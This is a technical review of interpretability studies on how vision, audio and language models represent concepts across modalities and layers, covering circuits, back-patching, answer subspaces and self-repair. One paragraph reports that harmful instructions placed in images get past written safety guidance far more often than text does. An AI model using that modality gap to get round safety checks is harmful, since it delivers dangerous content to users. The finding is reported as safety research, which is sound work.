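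Qwen3-VL had learned from text as well as images, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with image classifiers that had never received text. Directions from language models still raised the intended class's score, but only about 23% as much as the classifier's own directions did. Two-thirds of that effect also reached closely related classes. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that separately trained models mostly share broad categories.

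The representations of words and pictures can also start apart and become more similar in later layers. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared each image token with the words of an equivalent text at the same layer and recorded its highest cosine similarity. The average rose gradually across the layers of Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B, but in Gemma-3-12B it was high through most of the network.

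### Different components, similar work

They built five tasks with a text version and a picture version:

| Task | Text version | Picture version | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of objects | A picture of such objects | How many trees are there? |
| Arithmetic | A written calculation | A picture of the calculation | What is the result? |
| Colour ordering | A description of four coloured objects | A picture of the scene | What colour is the third from the left? |
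| Factual recall | A person's or landmark's name | A photograph | Which sport does this athlete play? |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A picture of the scene | Is it happy, sad or neutral? |

The pairs are not all equally close. In factual recall, for example, the picture version also requires the model to recognise the person.

For each model, task and modality, Nikankin and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of components that does most of the work. A component is an attention head or a single neuron at a particular position in the prompt. To score one, they paired each prompt with another that had a different answer and estimated how much the logit margin between the two answers would change if the component took its activation from the other prompt:

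effect ≈ |(activation in the other prompt − activation in this prompt) × average slope of the margin|

If a neuron's activation is 2 in one prompt and 5 in the other, and the margin falls by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

They then kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of all the others with those from the other prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the margin it preserves:

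faithfulness = (margin with the circuit − margin with nothing kept) / (full margin − margin with nothing kept)

For example, if the full margin is 6, the margin with nothing kept is −4 and the circuit's margin is 4, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for pictures.

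The circuits for the two modalities shared only 18% of their components on average. Nikankin and colleagues also divided each prompt into the data (the text or picture), the question, and the last position, where the answer forms. Corrected for chance, the overlap was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the last position. The low overlap for the question is surprising because its words are almost the same in both versions.

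The measure of overlap makes the circuits look somewhat more separate than they are. It divides the number of shared components by the number of distinct components in the two circuits combined. If two circuits of 100 components share 31, the overlap is 31/169, or about 18%, even though each shares nearly a third of its components. If one circuit is twice as large as the other and contains all of it, the overlap is only 50%.

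Circuits with different components can still do the same job. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the picture and text circuits, for example replacing the text circuit's question part with the picture circuit's, and measured faithfulness again. Swapping the question or answer parts made little difference, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components. So the models seem to handle the question and answer similarly in both modalities, with the main difference being how they process the content itself.

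### Copying late layers back

If image tokens resemble text only in late layers, the question's tokens may already have taken information from them by then. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ran the model once, recorded the image tokens' activations at a later layer, and ran it again with those activations copied into an earlier layer. This technique, back-patching, raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between pictures and text.

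The table covers four of the tasks, for models that did better with text. Accuracy is in per cent and gains are in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Text | Picture | Gain on pictures | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 | 70.9 | 4.2 | 50% |
| Counting | Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 | 73.4 | 2.9 | 18% |
| Colour ordering | Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.8 | 74.2 | 0.6 | 5% |
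| Colour ordering | Gemma-3-12B | 76.1 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Factual recall | Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5 | 68.1 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Factual recall | Pixtral-12B | 83.4 | 45.0 | 2.4 | 6% |
| Factual recall | Gemma-3-12B | 80.7 | 66.5 | 1.8 | 13% |
| Sentiment | Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.4 | 92.6 | 2.1 | 44% |
| Sentiment | Pixtral-12B | 98.3 | 69.7 | 17.8 | 62% |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 98.7 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 90% |

Back-patching closed a third of the gap on average, but it closed much of the gap for sentiment and almost none of it for colour ordering or factual recall. So late processing of image tokens can't be the main reason these models struggle to name the third object from the left or recognise an athlete.

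Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of source and destination layers and reported the gain from the best one for each model and task. With so many attempts, the best will usually show some gain by chance. Qwen's gain of 2.1 points on sentiment, for instance, corresponds to about five of 245 pictures. The larger gains are harder to explain by chance. Back-patching also raised the three models' accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs, again with the best layers.

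Back-patching gives the image tokens extra computation, which might help whether or not they resemble text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the text versions, whose tokens are already text. The gains were smaller than for pictures in about 79% of cases. In factual recall, however, the text versions gained more in over half the cases for Qwen and Gemma. Repeating the copying up to ten times adds more computation, but it almost always lowered accuracy.

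The text control is weaker than it looks, because text accuracy was often near its maximum. On sentiment, the text versions could gain at most 2.6 points, so they could not have matched Pixtral's 17.8-point gain. Back-patching also improved Pixtral's picture scores on counting and colour ordering by 1.3 and 4.0 points, even though Pixtral already did better with pictures than with text on those tasks and so had no text advantage to recover. Late image activations evidently contain something useful to earlier layers, but it may just be a better-processed picture.

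Back-patching is still similar to the intervention that van Sprang and colleagues proposed, but Nikankin and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy, not consistency.

### When the text changes the picture

A picture's activations can also depend on the words before it. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed questions before pictures of coloured shapes. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations for each shape to detect whether the question was about that shape. Accuracy was near chance in early layers and peaked in middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when they replaced the question with a plain description of the picture, so mentioning a shape was not enough to produce the effect.

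The model also uses this mark of relevance. Song and colleagues computed the average difference between a shape's activations when it was relevant and when it wasn't, then added this difference to the activations of an irrelevant shape. For example, when the model was asked how many green shapes were in a picture that had one, marking a blue cross as relevant could make it answer "2". These interventions changed about 60% of answers in the counting task and nearly all answers in the other tasks. They also worked on photographs.

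Later layers strengthened the attributes that the text emphasised. When the text told the model to focus on colour, a red square's activations moved further along the direction for "red" but changed much less along the direction for "square". An instruction to focus on shape had the opposite effect. To test whether this affects the answer, Song and colleagues froze the relevant shape's activations from a chosen layer onwards. The model then favoured the right colour by a smaller margin, even when the freezing began in the last few layers. But freezing stops all further processing of the shape, so the missing emphasis may not be the only cause of the smaller margin.

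This result also qualifies the claim that late image activations come too late to be used, because the answer still depends on them near the end of the network, at least in Qwen2.5-VL with the question placed first. The two studies are compatible if most of the information leaves the image tokens earlier and the late layers only adjust the model's confidence.

The same red square can give a stronger or weaker reading for "red" depending on the preceding text. A difference between its reading and that of a written description may therefore come from the prompt, so researchers who compare pictures and words need to keep the surrounding text and its position the same.

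### Does "harmful" carry over from text to images?

A direction that separates harmful written requests from harmless ones could fail on images for two reasons. The modality gap might shift the images' scores so that the cut-off for text no longer fits, or harmful and harmless images might not separate along the direction at all. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that written safety guidance worked less well when a harmful instruction was in an image. The rate of harmful responses rose from 0% with text to 51.5% with images in LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision. The models may have failed to represent the images as harmful, or represented them correctly and still complied. Testing the text direction on image activations and reporting both its AUROC and the average shift in score would help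 distinguish these explanations.

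## Which internal differences make the answers diverge?

When a model answers a recording and a matching picture differently, its activations for the two inputs differ in many ways, most of which may not affect the answer. Researchers have made the answers diverge by changing the few coordinates that encode the chosen option. These changes were much larger than natural differences, so they show how a disagreement can arise but not what usually causes one. For pictures, the best-supported cause is that some models recognise what is shown too late in processing.

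### Locating the answer

The most direct study is *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* by Cho and Park. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5, which all accept audio, images and text. Each model answered 1,350 multiple-choice items on external knowledge and 465 on spatial reasoning, all from XModBench. It received each item once as audio and once as an image, with the same four options in the same order. Depending on the model and task, the two answers differed on 23% to 70% of items.

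Cho and Park recorded the activation h at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses a letter. They trained a probe to predict the model's own choice, right or wrong. The probe computes a score for each letter:

s_k = w_k · h + b_k, for k = A, B, C, D

Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Three differences, such as s_A − s_D, s_B − s_D and s_C − s_D, determine all the others. The probe therefore needs only three of the activation's thousands of dimensions, which form the answer subspace.

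At the last layer, the three coordinates identified the model's choice in 94% to 99.7% of cases. When Cho and Park reordered the options, the decoded letter matched the model's new choice 95% to 99% of the time, even when the model kept its old letter and that letter now stood for a different option. The subspace thus tracks the letter the model is about to output. Different positions in it indicate conflicting answers, but not necessarily conflicting concepts of the thing the model heard and saw.

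In a simplified example, the model's state has two coordinates, x and y, and the scores for answers A, B, C and D are x, y, −x and −y. The recording puts the state at (1.6, 0.4), and the image puts it at (0.4, 1.2). The highest score is 1.6 for A with the recording and 1.2 for B with the image, so the two states lie in different answer regions and the model contradicts itself. In the real answer subspaces, the typical distance between the audio and image states was 1.9 to 5.3 times larger when the answers differed than when they agreed.

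### What predicts a disagreement

To look for other signs of disagreement, Cho and Park removed the answer subspace from each activation:

r = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are three perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. If the simplified picture had a third coordinate that didn't affect any score, an activation of (1.6, 0.4, 0.7) would leave r = (0, 0, 0.7).

A second probe learned to predict whether the two answers would differ, using the audio remainder, the image remainder and the difference between them. Its balanced accuracy was 64% to 72%, against 50% for chance. Removing the average offset between audio and images changed this accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, so a constant offset does not explain it. The probe's weights form three vectors, one for each input. Cho and Park kept the two directions that best summarise these vectors and called the result the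 disagreement-predictive subspace.

A linear probe inside the answer subspace did worse, with 50% to 65% at the last layer. Cho and Park conclude that the information predicting disagreement lies mainly outside that subspace, but this is true only for linear probes. Decoding the two letters from the answer subspace and checking whether they match would have a balanced accuracy of at least 91% in every condition, given the reported decoding accuracies. A linear probe cannot make this comparison for the same reason that it cannot recover truth from a layer's separate signs for polarity and for the product of truth and polarity. The remainder offers a weaker clue that does not depend on comparing the answers.

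### Pushing the two apart

The interventions changed the activation at a single layer, about three-quarters of the way through the network:

h′ = h + αBδ

Here B contains the directions of the chosen subspace, δ is the direction of the push within it, and α is the size of the push in standard deviations of that subspace's coordinates. In the answer subspace, the push pointed from the average position for the current letter towards the average position for the next letter. In the disagreement-predictive subspace, it pointed from the average position of agreeing items towards the average position of disagreeing items.

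The first four numeric columns show the percentage of answers that changed. The last two cover items for which the model first gave the same answer in both modalities, and show the percentage for which the answers differed after a push of 40 standard deviations in the answer subspace.

| Model and task | Answer, α = 2 | Answer, α = 40 | Disagreement, α = 40 | Random, α = 40 | One modality pushed | Both pushed |
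|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, knowledge | 4.0 | 98.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 98.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, spatial | 6.5 | 89.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemma, knowledge | 2.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 95.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemma, spatial | 11.0 | 82.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 76.7 | 25.0 |
| MiniCPM, knowledge | 10.5 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| MiniCPM, spatial | 8.5 | 99.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 6.7 |

A large push in the answer subspace changed nearly every answer, while an equally unusual push in the subspace that predicts disagreement had no more effect than a push in a random subspace. The large push in the answer subspace changed at most 3 of 100 answers when it was applied before the answer had become readable.

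The simplified picture shows why it matters whether one or both states move. Suppose both inputs initially lead to A:

| Push | Audio state | Image state | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.4) | A and A |
| (−1, 1) for audio only | (0.6, 1.4) | (1.0, 0.4) | B and A |
| (−1, 1) for both | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.0, 1.4) | B and B |
| (−0.4, 0.4) for both | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | A and B |

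The last row may explain the awkward result that moving both states by 5 standard deviations or less created more disagreement than moving one in all six conditions. A small push moves a state across a boundary only if the state is already close to it, and pushing both states gives each item two chances to change.

A push that reliably changes answers must create disagreement when applied to only one modality, so this part of the experiment adds less than it may seem to. It does show that the same large push usually moves both modalities to the same new answer, so audio and images evidently share much of the code for the letters.

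### Forty standard deviations

The main weakness is that the pushes were unrealistically large. When the answers naturally differed, the audio and image states were typically 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations apart in the answer subspace, so a push of 40 is at least 13 times larger. A push of 2 changed only 2% to 11% of answers. This may understate the effect of a natural difference, because the push always aimed at the next letter, which was often not the model's second choice. Even so, the study shows that misaligned answer states are enough to cause disagreement only when the misalignment is much larger than normal.

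The comparison between subspaces also depends on the unit used to measure the pushes. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the knowledge items, one standard deviation was 7.24 in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the disagreement subspace, so the largest answer push was almost nine times as long as the largest disagreement push. At nearly equal lengths (5 × 7.24 ≈ 36 and 40 × 0.84 ≈ 34), the answer push changed 9% of answers and the disagreement push 1.5%. The answer subspace still had the larger effect, but the gap was much smaller than 98% against 1.5%.

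Cho and Park also tried deleting each subspace. No deletion, even of the answer subspace, changed more than 9 of 240 answers. The model apparently has enough information elsewhere, in the rest of the activation or at other tokens, to produce the same letter. Cho and Park base no claim on this experiment, partly because the deletions removed different amounts of the activation. But it is evidence against treating the three coordinates as the only route to the answer.

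A more natural test would copy the whole activation from the audio run into the image run at the same layer and position. If the image run then gave the audio answer, the cause of the disagreement would be present in that activation, and copying only the three answer coordinates would show how much of it they carry. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend such a whole-state copy as the reference for any intervention on a part. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

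effect of the part + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole

If copying the whole activation moves the logit margin by 2 and copying one part moves it by 5, the rest of the activation must move it back by about 3. The part's larger effect doesn't show that it contains more of what the network normally uses. In one small model that classifies film reviews, intervening along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did.

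*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way that copying part of an activation from one input to another can change the answer when copying all of it would not. Suppose an activation's first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the answer, while the second can affect the answer but is always 0. One input gives (0, 0) and another gives (1, 0). Copying only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the second input to the first turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), and the answer changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged.

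Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess they measured to training methods that reward a larger effect. Cho and Park trained their probe only to read the answer, so that criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But a push of 40 standard deviations could have a larger effect than the whole natural difference just because the push is so large.

### When readable information does move the answer

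The failure of the disagreement push is less surprising given that each run contains only one modality and "the answers will differ" isn't one of the options. A signal that an item is contentious doesn't favor B over A. The push had also mostly faded by the last layer. In a check on 40 items, a push of 40 standard deviations had shrunk to 3.9 by the deeper layers and to 0.9 after the final rescaling.

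In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether four audio models use tone of voice, for example to tell a spoken question from a statement with the same words. DeSTA2.5-Audio labelled every clip a statement, although a probe on one of its late layers separated questions from statements perfectly. Adding the average difference between the two classes' activations to a model's activation moved its answer in the predicted direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding twice that difference raised the share of angry clips the model recognised from 37% to 100%. Swapping in the activation from a clip with the opposite tone also moved the answer, so the effect did not require artificial activations.

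These pushes did not restore the model's ability to tell the clips apart, because strong pushes also moved some clips without the target tone across the boundary. That resembles the misplaced cut-off of the small model that answered "yes" to every logic question. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a related gap in medical questions, where a readable direction can affect the answer but be a poor tool for correcting it. Erasing such a direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, yet pushing along fixed directions did not correct the errors.

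*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in which the text and the audio contradicted each other. Disabling the components that process the text raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 18–44% to 67–95%, which shows that the audio information remained usable. The paper also takes this as evidence that text actively suppresses audio, but the model would tend to follow the audio once the text was gone even if the text had merely outweighed it. The experiment provides little evidence about why the same content produces different answers in separate runs.

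### What separates the states in ordinary use

As Cho and Park acknowledge, difficulty could plausibly explain the predictive signal on XModBench. If a model knows the answer from both inputs, it gives the same letter twice. If it guesses independently each time, its letters differ 75% of the time. Signs of uncertainty in the activations would then predict disagreement without causing it. On the spatial items, the answers differed 54% to 70% of the time, which is close enough to the rate for guessing to make difficulty a serious possibility. In four of the six conditions, the model also settled on an answer later for items where its answers disagreed, and a moderate push changed those answers more easily.

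*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) studies prompts in which two modalities contradict each other, and attributes the model's choice to its relative uncertainty about each and a stable preference for one of them. When the modalities are run separately, one could test whether difficulty explains the diverging answers by comparing only items with similar logit margins. One could also check whether the signal that predicts divergence between modalities predicts answer changes between two rewordings in a single modality.

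Studies of pictures have come closer to identifying an upstream cause. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on facts about pictured things, such as which country a glacier is in, counting only things the models had recognised. Eleven models did worse when shown the picture than when given the name in text. When a language model reads a name, its early layers retrieve facts about it. In three LLaVA-family models, the identity of a pictured object became readable only in middle to late layers, after the layers that retrieve facts.

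To test whether the missed fact-retrieval step matters, researchers took questions that each LLaVA model got wrong but the original text-only model got right. They then copied the text model's early fact-retrieval outputs into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions and 13% with back-patching. Late recognition seems to explain some of these models' errors, but most remained after the intervention.

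Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found a similar problem when a prompt contradicted the model's memory. For example, they told the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked for its location, giving either its name or a photograph. For buildings, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2% of the time when given the name and 83% when given the photograph, although it could identify the buildings and had learned their true locations.

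When the prompt used a name instead of a photograph, early attention to the false statement suppressed retrieval of the remembered fact. When Paraselli and colleagues blocked that attention, the answers shifted strongly towards memory, but restoring the normal retrieval outputs largely cancelled the shift. With photographs, the same block had little effect, as expected if the building became recognisable too late for the statement to suppress anything. Copying the late image activations back into the first layer (back-patching) reduced the share of answers from memory almost to the rate for names. This is better evidence about ordinary disagreement than a push of 40 standard deviations, because the activations came from the model's own processing of the photograph. However, the detailed tests covered only three smaller models and the kinds of fact with the largest gaps. The larger Gemma-3-27B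 showed almost no bias towards memory with photographs.

The two studies also differ on when recognition happens. Venhoff and colleagues could read the identity of pictured objects from early layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Paraselli and colleagues blame slow recognition in these and other models. One possible reason is that the probes only had to distinguish 50 everyday categories, while the later study used particular people, buildings and artworks. Another is that a probe can read the identity before it is in a form that the model's early layers can match to a name.

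Speech may need a different explanation. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken and written versions of a question have similar representations in the middle layers, but their margins for the correct answer diverge in the last six. Speeding up the recordings by 20% corrected 61 of 178 errors that occurred only with speech. Overall accuracy on the roughly 1,000 questions rose by only 2.2 points, so the speedup must also have made about 40 correct answers wrong.

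When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, differences in that reasoning can also make its answers diverge. Sun and colleagues trained a model on its own step-by-step solutions to text questions, paired with images of the same questions, and its accuracy on images rose to match or exceed its accuracy on text. Cho and Park's models had to choose a letter immediately in both modalities, so differences in written reasoning cannot explain why the models' answers disagreed.

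## Why does training leave concepts inconsistent?

Ordinary training scores a model's output and leaves the model mostly free to encode concepts internally in any way that works. This explains why one concept can have different encodings in different layers or contexts, but not why two readings of it would be opposite. The best-supported explanation for opposite readings is that training can add components that counteract earlier ones without removing them. Another proposal is that networks learn a single regularity in several disconnected pieces. This could explain conflicting answers on unfamiliar inputs, but the main evidence for it comes from tiny networks that each produce one image.

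### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a layer has activation h and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. Someone rotates the activation with a matrix R and builds the reverse rotation into the next layer:

(W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h

The directions that represent concepts at one layer can change without affecting any output, as long as the next layer's weights change to compensate. The training loss stays the same, but a probe fitted to the old activations no longer works. The loss therefore does not directly favor a network in which "zebra" has the same direction at two layers. Transformers have less of this freedom because all layers add to one running total, but a concept's direction can still change as later layers add to that total.

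The output constrains the encoding indirectly. If the last step has to recognise large objects of every colour, it helps if their encodings all lie on the same side of its cut-off. But this constraint can be weak, which is one reason CLIP's encodings of pictures and captions stay apart.

### The same shift for red and blue

Yang and colleagues calculate how far this indirect pressure goes. They compare the encodings of one concept in two contexts. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and encodes four objects like this:

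| Colour | Small | Large | Shift from small to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Blue | (0, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, −1) |

The abstraction score α is the cosine similarity between the two shifts:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖) = (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6

A score of 1 means that the direction from small to large is the same for red and blue objects, and a score of −1 means that the two directions are opposite.

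The score predicts how well a probe trained on red objects will work on blue ones. If the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, its error rate on blue objects is about

error ≈ Φ(−α ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is how much the scores vary among blue objects of the same size. With σ = 0.5, the error rate in the example is about 9%. It would be about 1% if α were 1, 50% if α were 0, and 91% if α were −0.6. A low positive score makes the probe less reliable on blue objects, but its ranking reverses only if the score is negative.

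This formula assumes that the researcher adjusts the cut-off for the blue objects. In the example, the probe's direction is (2, 1), so the small and large red objects score 1 and 6, and the small and large blue objects score −1 and 2. A cut-off of 3.5, halfway between the red scores, labels both blue objects "small", although the probe ranks them correctly. So even a moderate difference in encoding can produce a wrong result, which a new cut-off would correct.

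The score is clearly negative for the early truth probes that ranked negated sentences backwards. At layer 7 it is about −0.58, if the general and polarity-dependent directions are perpendicular and the variance shares that Poulis and colleagues measured are proportional to the directions' squared lengths.

### Depth and nonlinear steps

To solve the course of training exactly, Yang and colleagues studied linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. They assumed, among other things, that the last step is always the best possible one for the current activations. After training, the score in the last of L hidden layers is given by

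arctanh α_final = (arctanh α_inputs + L × arctanh α_targets) / (L + 1)

Here α_inputs is the same score computed on the raw inputs, and α_targets is the score computed on the outputs the network should produce. The function arctanh stretches out scores near 1 and −1. If the inputs have a score of 0.2 and the targets 0.8, a network with one hidden layer ends with a score of 0.57 and one with six ends with 0.75. Adding layers brings the score closer to 0.8 but never above it.

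If the labels give size and colour separately, the targets and the final layer both have a score of 1, so training produces a consistent encoding even though the loss has no term for consistency. Next-word prediction does not guarantee this, because the right word may depend on a combination of concepts.

The score also rises from layer to layer within one network, from 0.32 at the first hidden layer of the six-layer example to 0.75 at the last. A probe trained on red objects should therefore misclassify more blue objects at the first hidden layer than at the last, so probes at the two layers would classify some blue objects differently. The score also rose across layers in small image networks that Yang and colleagues trained on coloured cubes and spheres, although those networks were not linear.

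For very wide layers, Yang and colleagues prove that two common kinds of nonlinear step, ReLU-like and S-shaped functions, cannot strengthen the score:

α_after = A × α_before, with A between 0 and 1

The factor A is never negative, so such a step weakens agreement between contexts but cannot reverse it. The law requires a wide layer whose activations have a symmetric structure. In the two-coordinate example above, ReLU replaces the negative coordinates of the blue objects with zero, and the score rises from 0.6 to 0.89.

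In this theory, a complete reversal can occur only if the data causes it. As the input score approaches −1, the score in a ReLU network also approaches −1, even with perfectly clean targets, whereas a linear network would still reach 1. Negation may be a comparable case, since "not" reverses the link between word association and truth. Apart from such cases, the theory predicts that encodings will differ between contexts and that a probe trained in one context will make some errors in another, but it predicts no systematic reversal.

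Yang and colleagues tested the nonlinear part of the theory in two pretrained models. In DINOv3, an image model, they replaced the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part of one layer at a time with a function that changes nothing, then measured the shape score for red and blue objects just after that layer. The score rose or stayed the same at all 24 layers. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, they used 18 translation concepts, such as the shift from an English word to its Spanish equivalent, with 80 word pairs each. Removing the nonlinear function in the last layer raised the score for all 18 concepts and increased the average from 0.207 to 0.242.

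The change had little practical effect. Probe accuracy on new word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, which is less than one extra correct word per concept in a test of 80 words. Accuracy was already high before the change, so a score of 0.207 does not indicate conflict. If 40 shifts of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.207 with one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.43 with a new shift, because averaging largely cancels out the parts specific to each word pair. Removing nonlinear functions throughout a network would not fix the inconsistency, since a network needs them to combine "not" with the rest of a sentence.

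### Later components that push back

Opposite readings can arise more directly from components that undo each other's work. Researchers noticed this when removing parts of language models did less damage than expected. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated, and that late feed-forward layers lowered the score of the model's own top token. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and would encourage it to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation, known as self-repair, occurred across model sizes and families but was imperfect.

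*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of this to a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers give "love" a high score as the next word because it has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that score, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

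Copy suppression produces self-repair without any reserve component becoming active. Suppose a copying head adds 4 to the score of a name and a suppressing head subtracts 1.5 in response. If the copying head is removed, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 2.5 instead of 4. In a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which began to copy the right name.

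Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like compensation is opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict:

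contribution = own part + γλ

The signal strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. For example, a unit with an own part of 0.5 and a slope γ of −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is gone, and 2 when it is reversed. Of the 81 units that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative.

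These models responded in the same way before instruction training, so the opposition evidently forms during pretraining. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units linked to words for truth and falsity, and studied a single task at a single token, so the 52 are weak evidence of how common opposition is elsewhere. They also used only statements that the models had judged correctly, so the opposing units reduced the right answer's margin without overturning it. A component that pushes towards "false" does not necessarily make its layer favour "false", because the running total may still favour "true".

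The same caution applies to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In five of seven model families, the updates from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both updates are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. In OLMo 7B, an open model, this pattern was absent after 5% of training, appeared by 21% and then grew stronger, so training must have produced it. Doubling one layer's update made the next layer oppose it more strongly, which shows that the pattern also depends directly on the previous layer.

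Along some of the strongest directions in a layer's update, the next layer selectively removed almost exactly what the first had added. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next deletes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. If they are right, a probe could find a concept at one layer that is gone at the next. But cancelling a signal leaves zero, so this mechanism better explains why a probe's reading disappears than why it reverses.

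### Copying first, correction later

Opposite answers become likely when the later components are strong enough to change which answer leads. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) observed such components forming during training in the Pythia models, which have many saved checkpoints. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

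Early in training, the models tended to choose the repeated name. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name in only 31.7% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name by this point, and replacing their output with an average from other prompts shifted the model's output towards the right name. The head that later suppresses the repeated name directed less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention at 2,000 steps, but 85% a thousand steps later.

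Dahiya and Blondin also copied the finished suppressing head's parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 68.7%. Across three model sizes, copying the head closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preference.

The copying seems to survive in the finished model. Scrambling the activation at the first mention of the repeated name improved the right answer's margin by 2.15 at the low point and by 2.08 at the end of training. This suggests that training mostly added a correction after the copying instead of removing it. A reading taken after the copying but before the correction could then favour "John" while the output favours "Mary". That would fit the earlier finding that weakening the last layers exposes errors.

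It is less clear why training produces this pattern. McDougall and colleagues suggest that suppression heads may correct crude copying learned earlier, which the Pythia results support, or may keep the model from being overconfident. Once a model copies too readily, any component that lowers the copied word's probability reduces the loss, so training tends to strengthen it. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first, and their detailed account covers one task in three fairly small models.

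### One regularity in several pieces

Backup heads show that a network can contain more than one way of doing the same thing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these heads by measuring which ones gain influence after the main heads are removed. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that training towards a fixed goal generally produces such duplication. In their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, a network learns one regularity in disconnected pieces, and these pieces interfere with unrelated abilities.

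Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw one image. Such a network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each neuron's activation also varies with position, so researchers can display it as a picture too.

A network from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target, draws a nearly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues took a layered version of that network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look the same, but in the bred network symmetric patterns appear in early layers and persist, while in the trained one the two halves don't match until the last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth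 or make it wink, whereas such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

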